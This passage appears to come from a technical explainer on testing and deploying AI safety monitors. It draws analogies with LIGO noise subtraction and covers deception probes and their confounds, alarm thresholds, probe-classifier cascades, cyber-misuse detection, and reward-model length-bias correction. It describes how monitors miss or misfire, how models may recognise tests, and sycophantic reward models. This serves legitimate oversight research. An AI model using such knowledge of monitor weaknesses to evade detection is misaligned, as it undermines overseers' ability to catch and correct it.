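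The team ran two more tests with artificial noise. They first added noise to the strain and gave the software the source of that noise, and the software removed it almost completely. They then gave the software random noise unrelated to the strain. In this case the software should subtract nothing, and the strength of the cleaned data stayed within 2% of the original at every frequency.

LIGO can also check continuously whether subtraction damages real signals. According to *Open Data from LIGO, Virgo, and KAGRA* (2026), LIGO moved its mirrors to simulate faint signals from 18 spinning neutron stars almost all the time between April 2024 and January 2025. A subtraction method that weakens these signals would probably weaken real ones of the same kind. Such checks still matter because physicists now use more flexible methods. Reissel, Lantz and colleagues (2026), in *From Post Hoc Subtraction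 to Source Suppression*, report that subtraction with machine learning increased the volume of space LIGO can search by 4.3%.

### A protocol for AI monitors

In the equivalent test for an AI monitor, the developer plants cases whose correct labels they already know. The most important cases are examples of wanted behaviour that closely resemble unwanted behaviour, because the monitor is most likely to flag those by mistake.

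| Planted case | For a deception probe | For a special-casing monitor | Desired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good behaviour | A correct answer to a factual question | A general solution to a routine problem | Sets the normal level |
| Good behaviour that resembles bad | A story with a lying narrator, an honest mistake, or an explanation of how accounting fraud works | A calendar function with a necessary branch for leap years, or a lookup table that the user requested | Stays at the normal level |
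| Bad behaviour in a new setting | A lie in a negotiation, if the training examples were all about general knowledge | Special-casing in a programming language absent from the training data | Rises |

The developer fixes the monitor and its threshold before running the test, then reports the results for each kind of case separately, because an overall false alarm rate can hide a serious fault. Suppose fiction makes up 1% of the good runs, and a monitor flags 80% of the fiction and 0.2% of the rest. The overall false alarm rate is only about 1%, but the monitor is useless for anyone who writes novels.

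Small tests can also be misleading. If a probe flags none of 20 stories, its false alarm rate on similar stories could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 300 stories and no alarms, that limit falls to 1%. The stories need to vary in length, language and subject, since a probe may be safe in some settings and unsafe in others, as with the channels that responded only at low frequencies. If the developer used these stories to choose among several probes, the final test needs new ones.

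A signal used for subtraction needs a stricter test, because even a slight response to good work distorts the result. The developer can plant programs of different quality that don't special-case anything. Suppose the estimated unwanted part is 2 points for programs that average 40 and 10 points for programs that average 80. The corrected scores are 38 and 70, so the subtraction has shrunk a real improvement of 40 points to 32. The estimate should have been zero for all of these programs, and its rise with quality directly measures how much the signal responds to good work.

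The test also depends on how the developer plants a case. Pasting a finished lie into a transcript resembles adding a simulated wave to the strain alone. This is a fair test for a second model that reads only text, but for a probe it may leave out the computation that would have produced the lie, because the model reads the words without having chosen them. Creating a situation in which the model writes the lie itself is closer to a hardware injection. Replaying that run later to record its activations, as Oldfield and colleagues did, loses little information.

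The developer should also check that the monitor's successes are not due to chance. Virgo's physicists did this for their vetoes by shifting the vetoed periods by up to 50,000 seconds in either direction. The real vetoes removed only about one in 10,000 of the candidate events in a search, but none of 1,000 shifted versions removed as many. For an AI monitor, the developer can repeatedly shuffle the scores among runs of the same task. Unless the real scores separate good runs from bad ones better than nearly all the shuffled versions do, there is no evidence that the monitor detects anything within a task.

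Planted cases can also test the people who review alarms. LIGO sometimes put blind injections, simulated signals that only a small team knew about, into its original detectors to see how the other scientists would handle an apparent discovery. A developer can likewise mix planted runs with real alarms without telling the reviewers.

An observatory can drop 69 channels that fail this test and still have thousands left, but an AI developer may have only a handful of signals, several from the same network, and each may respond slightly to wanted behaviour. A signal that responds to fiction could still serve as an alarm for a coding agent that never writes any. A signal that rises with honest quality is a poor choice for subtraction unless the developer can measure that response and correct for it. The developer should repeat the test whenever the model changes, since new activations may change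 what an old probe measures.

### Probes that track the wrong property

A confound is a property that accompanies the one a developer wants to detect. If all the deceptive training examples and none of the honest ones contain an instruction to lie, a probe can separate the two groups perfectly by detecting the instruction.

In a well-known early demonstration, *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) examined contrast-consistent search, a method for finding what a model believes without labels. The method pairs each question with the answer "yes" and with the answer "no", then trains a probe on the model's activations for both versions. The probe is trained only to be confident and to give the two versions probabilities that add up to 1. The hope was that a probe meeting these conditions would track truth.

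Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can meet the consistency and confidence requirements equally well by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could track whether a question mentions an animal. It would output 1 for the "yes" version and 0 for the "no" version if the question does, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two outputs would always add up to 1 and the probe would always be confident, but it would have learned nothing about the answers.

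The problem also appeared in experiments. When the researchers added one of two irrelevant words at random to film reviews, the method often detected which word had been added rather than whether the review was positive. When they added the opinion of a fictional character called Alice, it tended to detect her opinion.

Labels prevent some of these errors, because a random word does not help to predict the label. But they do not prevent errors caused by a confound that always accompanies the label. A lie detector can come to respond to disobedience for this reason, as in the tests by von Klinski and colleagues.

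The way to expose a confound is to vary it separately from the behaviour. Suppose that a probe gives these average scores:

| | The model lies | The model is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Told to lie | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Not told to lie | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The table shows that this probe mostly detects the instruction, which raises the score by 0.65 on average, while lying raises it by 0.15. The probe would raise false alarms when a model refused to lie, and it would miss most lies that nobody had requested. A test that compared only the top left cell with the bottom right would not reveal this problem, because scores of 0.9 and 0.1 look excellent. A developer should fill in all four cells for every plausible confound, although no list of confounds can be complete.

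### The difficulty of labelling deception

The cell for lies that nobody requested is hard to fill, and the comparison with gravitational waves no longer holds here. Physicists can predict from theory how a wave affects the mirrors, so they can imitate one whenever they like and know exactly what they injected. Developers have no comparable theory for making a model deceive someone for its own reasons, or for confirming that it has done so.

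Testing a detector for strategic deception requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the field does not yet have such examples, and they consider this a central obstacle. They also examine several proposed workarounds, which they think are valuable but probably insufficient on their own.

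A model can make a false statement without lying, because it might not know the truth or might be playing a character. To call a statement strategically deceptive, a researcher needs evidence that the model had the correct information and that misleading someone served some aim. The transcript often fits more than one explanation.

Each of the usual sources of examples has a weakness. Instructing a model to lie produces many false statements, but the model may only be following the instruction. Training a model to hide something gives the researcher more control, but the result may not resemble deception that arises without such training. The labels for such models can also depend on their written reasoning, as in *Did you lie?*, so a model that deceived without writing down its reasoning would be harder to label. Incidents from ordinary use are the most realistic, but they are rare and often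 ambiguous.

Wrong labels can bias a test towards the worse detector. Suppose a test set contains 100 false answers labelled deceptive, of which 20 are really honest mistakes. A perfect detector flags only the 80 lies, so it appears to miss a fifth of the cases. A detector that flags every false answer appears to catch all 100. The second detector looks better unless the test set also includes honest mistakes that are correctly labelled.

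Good behaviour is usually easier to produce and label than deception. A developer can ask for a story about a liar or an essay on fraud and be fairly sure that the model is not trying to deceive anyone. Honest mistakes take more care, but a developer can reasonably use questions that the model consistently gets wrong even when it has every reason to be accurate. The safety test therefore transfers to AI fairly well. A probe that fails it has a real fault, but passing shows only that the probe ignores the kinds of good behaviour tested, and it may still miss deception.

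A monitor for special-casing can be tested much more firmly than a general deception detector, because a developer can label both good and bad runs without deciding what the model believed or intended. The developer can read the extra branches in the code and use held-back tests to check whether the program works on other inputs.

Planted cases have another weakness that LIGO does not share, because a model may be able to tell a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* trained probes to detect this difference in activations. If the planted lies look artificial and the honest examples come from real conversations, a deception probe may separate them by how artificial they look. Good and bad cases should therefore come from the same source and look equally realistic. Even then, a model that recognises both as tests may behave differently in real use.

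## Turning a score into an alarm

Even a probe that passes every test on planted cases can make a poor alarm, because misbehaviour is usually much rarer in real use than in the tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of one million conversations, and the probe has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The probe flags 90 of the 100 bad conversations and 9,999 of the 999,900 good ones. Reviewers would have to read 10,089 conversations to find 90 bad ones, so under 1% of the alarms are real.

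The AUROC does not reveal this problem. If the scores of good and bad conversations follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with these two rates has an AUROC of about 0.995. AUROC is calculated over every possible threshold, including ones nobody would use because they would flag half of all good conversations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, therefore compared monitors only at false alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale that gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as 1% to 10%.

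### A stricter threshold

The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold. The table shows what this does to the monitor in the example, still assuming bell curves.

| False alarm rate | Detection rate | Bad conversations flagged | Good conversations flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 46% | 46 | 100 | 31% |

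With the strictest threshold, reviewers read only about 146 conversations, but the monitor misses more than half of the misbehaviour. Bell curves are also least reliable at such extremes, where a few strange but harmless conversations can score higher than the curve predicts.

Developers often decide first how many false alarms they can accept, then look for the threshold that catches the most unwanted behaviour within that limit. For Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, published in 2025, researchers tried many combinations of thresholds for the classifiers that read prompts and answers. They kept the combination that caught the most attacks while adding at most 0.5% to the false alarm rate on real multi-turn conversations. The limit was 5% each for single-turn requests and a test set with many borderline prompts.

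A strict limit requires many safe examples. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m safe conversations, none of them used in training. The threshold is too low if more than a share α of all safe conversations would score above it. This can happen only if none of the m examples came from that top share, which has a probability of (1 − α)^m. Keeping this risk to 5% requires

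m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

This comes to 59 safe conversations for a false alarm limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* uses this calculation to test monitors on four tasks under false alarm limits of 5% and 10%. On two of the tasks, recognising high-stakes requests and predicting whether a model would refuse a request, monitors that combined activations with text features had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935. With thresholds set for the 5% limit, they caught only 64% of the high-stakes requests and 72% of the refusals. The thresholds were stricter than necessary, since the actual false alarm rates were 0.7% and 2.4%. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from guaranteeing a limit with few examples; the high-stakes task had only 69 for setting the threshold. Activations still helped, since monitors that used only the text caught 38% and 61%.

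In the third, harder task, the monitor had to predict whether an agent would carry out a malicious instruction planted in a tool result it had read. The agent used a seven-billion-parameter model, and the researcher ran each case ten times. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual runs, but at the 5% false-alarm limit it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe run. The limit was demanding because it applied to whole cases, and a case counted as a false alarm if any of its safe runs set off the monitor.

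Another probe on the same task had a threshold meant to flag at most 10% of cases with safe runs, but it flagged 14 of 75, or 18.7%. The probability of a rate this high would have been about 0.2% if the cases used to set the threshold had resembled the test cases. The two sets had different user tasks, and a threshold that suits one set may not suit another. The fourth task, in which an agent used a web browser, had only 23 independent groups of safe runs. Even the 10% limit needs 29, so the study set no threshold for this task.

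Choosing a monitor by its AUROC can also lead to the wrong choice. When the researcher retrained the refusal monitor to do well at low false alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit its detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and its actual false alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This is only an illustration, because the researcher had already seen the test results, and a version trained for the 5% limit did worse than the original.

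### Pooling scores over a conversation

Combining several scores from the same conversation can also improve a monitor. Suppose a monitor scores each turn separately, and bad turns score two standard deviations higher than good ones on average. If it flags 1% of good turns, it catches 37% of bad ones. The table shows its performance on four-turn conversations if it flags 1% of good conversations and its errors on different turns are independent.

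| | Average of the four scores | Highest of the four scores |
|---|---|---|
| All four turns are bad | 95% caught | 61% caught |
| One turn is bad | 9% caught | 22% caught |

Averaging works better for persistent misbehaviour because random errors partly cancel out, while the highest score works better for a single bad turn.

But taking the highest score means that every extra score is another chance of a false alarm. If each of n scores has an independent false alarm rate p, then

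false alarm rate for the whole conversation = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If scores are independent, a 5% false-alarm rate per score gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten scores and a 64% chance over 20. Probes that score every token have far more chances to raise one. If one safe token in 100,000 crosses the threshold, a safe run of 20,000 tokens has an 18% chance of setting off an alarm. To keep that chance at 1%, only one safe token in two million could cross it.

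Scores of neighbouring tokens are not independent, because they depend on much of the same text. If a fraction p of safe tokens cross the threshold, the false alarm rate for conversations of n tokens can be anywhere between p and n × p, so a developer cannot calculate it from p and n alone. The developer can instead set the threshold using whole conversations, by recording the highest token score in each safe conversation and choosing a threshold that only 1% of these scores exceed. The safe conversations need to be as long as real ones, because a longer conversation has more tokens that might cross the threshold. The reported detection rate of the deception probe for Llama 3.3 70B was too high because its threshold was based on individual tokens.

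Smoothing the scores reduces false alarms from single odd tokens. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used a moving average:

new average = 0.5 × token score + 0.5 × old average

The prompt's score is the highest value this average reaches. If one token scores 1 and the rest score 0, the average never exceeds 0.5. Four consecutive tokens that score 1 raise it to 0.94. With a threshold of 0.9, an isolated spike therefore doesn't trigger the alarm, but a short harmful passage still does. The software only has to store one number between tokens.

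### Cascades

A cascade checks everything with a monitor that uses little compute, then checks the flagged conversations with one that uses more. In the example, the first monitor flags 90 bad conversations and 9,999 good ones. If the second has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, it flags about 86 of those bad conversations and 100 of the good ones, so 46% of the final alarms are real. The cascade catches 86% of the misbehaviour, whereas the first monitor alone, with its threshold raised to allow 100 false alarms, would catch only 46% of the misbehaviour.

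This calculation assumes that the second monitor's 1% false alarm rate also holds for the good conversations that the first one flagged. But whatever caused the first monitor to flag them may also cause the second to do so. If the second monitor flagged 20% of them, it would raise about 2,000 false alarms, and only 4% of alarms would be real. A developer should therefore measure the second monitor's false alarm rate on good conversations that the first has flagged. The calculation also assumes that the 95% detection rate holds for the bad conversations that reach the second monitor.

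The cost of a cascade per conversation is

total cost = cost of first monitor + share passed on × cost of second monitor

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that a probe uses 0.1% of the main model's computation. If the second monitor uses as much computation as the main model and receives 1% of conversations, the cascade adds 1.1%. In their tests on requests for help with biological weapons, using a probe as the first stage cut the computation needed for the best classifier by more than a factor of ten, with little loss in performance. Sometimes the cascade did slightly better than the classifier alone. They attribute this to the probe and the classifier making different mistakes, so that the probe screened out more would-be false alarms than real attacks.

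This benefit might not survive a deliberate attack, because an attacker who fools the first, lower-compute monitor never faces the second. Those early tests used attacks aimed at other classifiers. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues had people attack a complete cascade for an estimated 1,736 hours. Of about 198,000 attempts, one produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions, and none did so for all eight.

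In that system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

During a month of live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the cascade flagged 0.05%. For every million exchanges, that is about 55,000 second-stage checks and 500 alarms. The cascade used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier version that ran a separate classifier on every exchange.

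Anthropic compares the 0.05% with 0.38% for its original system. However, when the researchers rebuilt the original design with new thresholds, it flagged only 0.073%, and a cascade without a probe flagged 0.036%. The probe therefore probably accounts for little of the drop in alarms. Its clearest contribution was to reduce computation.

OpenAI uses a cascade to monitor its own models during training and testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes classifiers that read activations at every generated token and pass suspicious activity to a series of automated investigators, each using more computation than the last. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation between the probes and the human response. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about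 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so a false alarm that is hard to dismiss can stop a training run.

### Detecting cyber misuse in long runs

In November 2026, Alfano, Stein and colleagues at the AI company Reflection AI published *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, which tests a probe on long agent runs. The probe is meant to catch both harmful requests and harmful help from the company's model, Beam. It updates a memory of 128 numbers at each token, so its score also depends on earlier messages.

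The researchers used a language model to divide each run into chunks, such as a single request or action, and label each chunk as harmful or harmless. They trained the probe on more than a million labelled chunks. They used a separate validation set to choose thresholds that flagged at most 1% or 5% of harmless runs, because one false flag can interrupt an entire session. The table compares the probe's results on 6,282 test runs with those of Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that judged each chunk in a single call.

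| | Probe, 1% limit | Kimi K3, 1% limit | Probe, 5% limit | Kimi K3, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 65.0% | 27.7% | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmful runs caught | 80.2% | 64.9% | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless runs flagged | 0.98% | 1.22% | 5.44% | 5.85% |

At the 5% limit, the probe was much better at finding the harmful chunks but only slightly better at identifying which runs contained any. The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because the same labelling procedure produced both its training data and the test labels.

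The probe often gave its first alarm late. Of the 2,828 harmful runs, the first alarm came before the first harmful chunk in 279, during that chunk in 1,586 and after it in 795. The probe missed the other 168. For a system meant to stop harm as it happens, the 795 late alarms are partial failures, although they count as successes in the run-level detection rate.

False alarm rates varied widely between kinds of data. With the threshold for the 5% limit, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users. It flagged about 19% of harmless runs from Gray Swan, a company that supplied attack data, though that estimate is imprecise. With the stricter threshold, it flagged 0.09% of the coding sessions. If the probe caught harmful runs as often as in the main test, a million such sessions with 100 harmful ones would produce about 900 false alarms and 80 real ones. Only about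 8% of the alarms would be real, so the probe would still need a second stage.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks that had got past Beam's existing safeguards. At the 5% limit, the probe reduced the share of attack attempts that succeeded without an alarm from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so this result does not show how well the probe would work against someone trying to avoid it.

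### Running probes inside serving software

Software that serves a model to many users processes their tokens together in batches, and the batch changes at every step. A probe therefore needs a record of which activations belong to which conversation. *Undercurrent* rebuilds this record at each step for vLLM, a widely used serving program.

An inline probe scores the activations while generation waits, so it can stop an answer, although vLLM usually produces at least one more token first. If the probe has a time limit, the developer must decide whether the answer should continue or stop when the probe exceeds it. An asynchronous probe reads activations from a queue without delaying the answer, but its alarm may come too late to prevent harm. By default, Undercurrent discards the oldest activations when this queue is full.

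Alfano and colleagues measured the slowdown from holding back each token until its score arrived. With 64 simultaneous users and four processors, sharing one of the processors with the probe cut output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor cut output by only 0.6%, but lowered output per processor by about 20%.

### Estimating how common misbehaviour is

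A monitor can help to estimate how common misbehaviour is even when most of its alarms are false. If r is the true rate of misbehaviour, the flagged conversations consist of the bad ones it catches and the good ones it flags by mistake:

flag rate = r × detection rate + (1 − r) × false alarm rate

Solving for r gives

r = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% flags 1.5% of conversations. The estimated share of conversations with the unwanted behaviour is (1.5 − 1) / (90 − 1), or about 0.56%. The flag rate is almost three times this estimate.

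The result is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the developer measured that rate on 10,000 safe conversations, it is uncertain by about 0.2 percentage points either way at 95% confidence, so the true rate of misbehaviour could be anywhere from 0.34% to 0.78% even if the detection rate is exactly right. If 100 conversations in a million are bad, the monitor flags 1.009% of all conversations, and a developer who believed the false alarm rate was 1.01% would estimate a misbehaviour rate below zero. The false alarm rate can also differ between test data and live traffic by much more than this, as it did for the cyber probe.

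A small hand-labelled sample avoids the need to know either rate. The developer picks conversations at random from live traffic, has people label them, and uses the labels to correct the flag rate:

estimate = share flagged in all traffic + share bad in sample − share flagged in sample

Prediction-powered inference estimates the share of conversations that are bad by using a human-labelled random sample to correct the monitor's flag rate. Suppose the monitor flags 1.5% of a million conversations. In a random sample of 2,000, people find 14 bad conversations (0.7%), while the monitor flags 36 (1.8%). The monitor's rate is 1.1 percentage points too high in the sample, so the estimate for all the conversations is 1.5% − 1.1% = 0.4%. If the labels are correct, this method is right on average however bad the monitor is, but a bad monitor makes the estimate less precise.

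For rare behaviour, the loss of precision can be serious. With the error rates above, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.23 percentage points. Using the hand labels alone would give about 0.17, so the monitor has made the estimate worse. This happens because false alarms outnumber bad conversations and add more variation than they remove. A weight on the correction solves the problem:

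estimate = share bad in sample + w × (share flagged in all traffic − share flagged in sample)

The best weight is the covariance of labels and flags divided by the variance of the flags, the same formula as for the noise canceller. Here it is about 0.34, so the estimate is 0.7% + 0.34 × (1.5% − 1.8%), or about 0.6%. The formula lowers the estimate because the sample happened to contain too many flagged conversations, and so probably too many bad ones. The standard error falls to 0.14 percentage points. Matching that with hand labels alone would take about 2,850 labelled conversations.

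When only 100 conversations in a million are bad, a random sample of 2,000 will usually contain none of them. Reviewers can learn more by labelling a large share of the flagged conversations and a separate sample of the rest. The labels on flagged conversations show how many alarms are real, but the number of misses is still hard to estimate. If reviewers read 2,000 unflagged conversations and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident only that no more than 0.15% of the unflagged ones are bad. That limit allows about 1,500 misses in a million conversations, although the monitor in the example misses only ten.

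## Subtracting the unwanted part from scores and activations

An alarm works best when misbehaviour is rare and someone can look at each case. Some unwanted effects are instead small and present almost everywhere, such as the bias of reward models towards long answers. A reward model is a language model that grades answers. Developers show people pairs of answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train the model to score the preferred answer higher. They then use its scores to train other models. People often prefer the longer answer, so reward models tend to give credit for length itself, and models trained on their scores become wordy. An alarm for this bias would flag nearly every answer, so developers try to subtract it.

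### Removing length from a reward

The crudest correction deducts a fixed amount per character. The amount is hard to choose because reward models use different scales, and a deduction that is large for one may be negligible for another. A regression can estimate it from answers that the reward model has already scored:

deduction per unit of length = cov(reward, length) / var(length)

This is the noise canceller's formula for the best weight, with length as the reference signal. It is right only if length carries no information about quality, but a thorough answer often takes more words. Suppose that

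reward = quality + 0.5 × length

with var(length) = 1 and cov(quality, length) = 0.3. The correct deduction is 0.5, but the regression finds (0.3 + 0.5) / 1 = 0.8, which gives

corrected reward = quality − 0.3 × length

If two answers are equally good, the longer one now scores lower. Checking whether the corrected reward still correlates with length can't reveal this problem. The covariance here is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and regression always makes it zero, however much of the wanted part it removes.

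The corrected reward may still be an improvement. If quality has a variance of 1, the correction raises the reward's correlation with quality from 0.92 to 0.95. If quality and length had a covariance of 0.4, the correction would lower that correlation from 0.93 to 0.92. A developer needs an independent measure of quality to tell which case applies.

One way to find the right deduction is to compare answers that differ only in length. In this example, padding an answer without improving it raises the reward by 0.5 per unit of length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to test five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a correct answer of about 170 words, a padded version of that answer of about 480 words, and a wrong answer of about 180 words. An older reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one more often when the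 correct one was padded. Several newer models did so less often when it was padded. Their developers had used training data designed to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

### Fitting a curve

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the straight line with a curve. To correct an answer's score, the method fits a line to the scored answers closest to it in length, giving the nearest ones the most weight, and subtracts the line's value at that length. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. The method needs no new labels or training, and correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor.

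They tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Across 33 reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points, or 3.1 when they applied a fixed length penalty first. The fixed penalty alone added a little over two points. Part of these gains comes from the benchmark. The shorter answer is the better one in 60% of the pairs, so any correction that penalises length has an advantage.

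The method assumes that true quality is unrelated to length. For cases where this is false, Huang and colleagues add a multiplier that controls how much of the fitted curve to subtract. In the worked example, it should be 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63. On RewardBench, a multiplier of 1.4 gave the best average, but it increased the largest loss for any reward model from one point to three. Developers cannot determine the right multiplier from the data used for the fit, so they need some information about quality from another source.

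The corrected scores also worked better for training than the original ones. Huang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on preferences labelled by one of the reward models. They measured how often a judge preferred its answers to a reference model's, adjusting for length. Correcting the scores raised this win rate from 41.8% to 51.4% and shortened the average answer from 2,404 to 1,867 characters. A fixed length penalty raised the win rate to 50.0%, so it gave most of the same benefit.

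*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes FiMi-RM, a method that builds the correction into the reward model. A small neural network learns to predict the reward from the length alone. The reward model then trains to agree with human preferences while keeping its rewards uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps so that the small network can track the bias as it changes.

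The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A constant deduction per token would therefore take too much from long answers or too little from short ones. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy rose from 57% to 66% on pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer. It fell from 81% to 74% where they had preferred the longer one, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

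Zhao, Cai and colleagues argue that the fall only shows the loss of a shortcut. Models trained with the new scores won more comparisons when the results were adjusted for length. But they acknowledge that people may have good reasons to prefer longer answers. If so, forcing the correlation to zero causes the same error as in the worked example, whatever the shape of the curve.

### Replacing one bias with another

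Even a correct deduction for length can make a trained model worse, because the reward may contain other biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when developers remove one bias from a reward and then train a model on the corrected reward.

Reinforcement learning usually includes a term that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. The ideal result under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

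starting probability × exp(reward / β)

where a smaller β allows larger changes. Suppose a reward gives 1 point per unit of length and 0.5 per unit of confident wording, and β is 1. In the starting model's answers, both features follow bell curves with variance 1, and their covariance is c. Training then raises average confidence by 0.5 + c. If the developer removes the reward for length, it rises by 0.5.

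| Covariance c in the starting model | Rise in confidence, original reward | Rise in confidence, length removed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

In the top row, the starting model's long answers tend to be hedged, so the reward for length had been lowering the model's confidence. Removing that reward makes the trained model more overconfident, whereas in the bottom row the same correction makes it less overconfident. A developer who checks the corrected reward on a fixed collection of answers gets the same result in all three cases, because c depends on the starting model, not on that collection.

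Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They hold the reward, the correction and the audit data fixed and change only the starting model. Depending on that model, the correction can succeed, succeed while shifting another bias, shift another bias without improving quality, or remove too much and lower quality. Every score computed from the audit data is the same in all four cases, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer.

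They also produced the effect by training a three-billion-parameter Llama model on a reward that included a length penalty, with four runs at each penalty strength. The strongest penalty cut average length from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and the AUROC for predicting correct answers from that confidence fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on open trivia questions dropped from 56% to 41%, although multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the damage. It is less certain that it did so by redirecting training towards confident wording, since shorter answers might also leave out useful reasoning.

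The same researchers retested the calibration method of Huang and colleagues. Across all answers to one set of prompts, it cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 over five reward models. Within individual prompts, however, the four newest reward models all penalised length after calibration, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one, whichever direction that had been. The overall correlation reflects differences between prompts as well as differences between answers to the same prompt, but only the latter affect which answer wins. The researchers who ran the retest have a competing method, though they report that it also lowered quality for one of the five reward models.

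They recommend checking the corrected reward by optimising against it and examining the resulting answers. A developer can do a short training run, or use best-of-N selection, which generates many answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. They advise repeating this with at least two starting models from different families. The developer should compare the results under the original and corrected rewards, measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, which is agreeing with users regardless of the facts. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported results to rule out a switch to another bias, though even a full report would cover only the measured features.

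### Projecting out a direction

Developers can also subtract inside the network. If v is a direction of length 1 that a probe has linked to the unwanted behaviour, and h is the list of activations for a token, then

new h = h − (h · v)v

The formula removes the probe's reading, h · v, so that afterwards the reading along v is zero for every token.

Projecting out the unwanted direction v also shrinks any wanted feature that overlaps with it. Suppose v is (1, 0) and a wanted feature lies along u = (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Projection turns u into (0, 0.8), which reduces its amplitude by 20% and its power, the square of the amplitude, by 36%. In general, the share of power lost is the square of the cosine. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 activations typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so removing one reduces the other's power by about 0.02%. Serious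 damage therefore occurs when the network represents a wanted feature similarly to the unwanted one.

Fein and colleagues used projection to correct reward models. They found a direction for length by subtracting the average activations for concise correct answers from those for padded ones. They then removed this direction from the last layer's activations, just before the model computes its score. In best-of-N tests with 64 answers per prompt, the average absolute correlation between reward and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

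The right amount to subtract varied between models. In one experiment, the researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and recorded which level the reward model scored highest. They then measured the correlation between the highest-scoring level and whether the model could identify the correct answer. The table gives this correlation after subtracting different multiples of the projection onto the confidence directions.

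| Reward model | No projection | Half | Full | One and a half times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

Full projection doubled the correlation for the first model but eliminated most of it for the other two. Those two were better calibrated to begin with, so more of what the projection removed was probably useful.

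Projection did not work for sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases, even though they could identify the right answer without the suggestion. The researchers could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other losses. A linear method cannot easily separate agreeing with a correct user from agreeing with a mistaken one if the two lie along nearly the same direction.

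### What LEACE guarantees

The choice of direction also determines whether the information is gone. If a developer projects out the weights of a logistic regression, that classifier stops working, but another linear classifier may still find the property. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess exactly when the average activations are the same in every group, for example in deceptive and honest runs. The result holds for any of the standard convex losses.

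Many edits meet this condition, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared change. With two groups, it can be written as

new x = x − d × [d · C⁻¹(x − m)] / [d · C⁻¹d]

where d is the difference between the group averages, m is the overall average and C is the covariance matrix of the activations. The fraction measures the property with the covariance-corrected direction that a good probe would use, and the edit then moves the activations along the difference of means.

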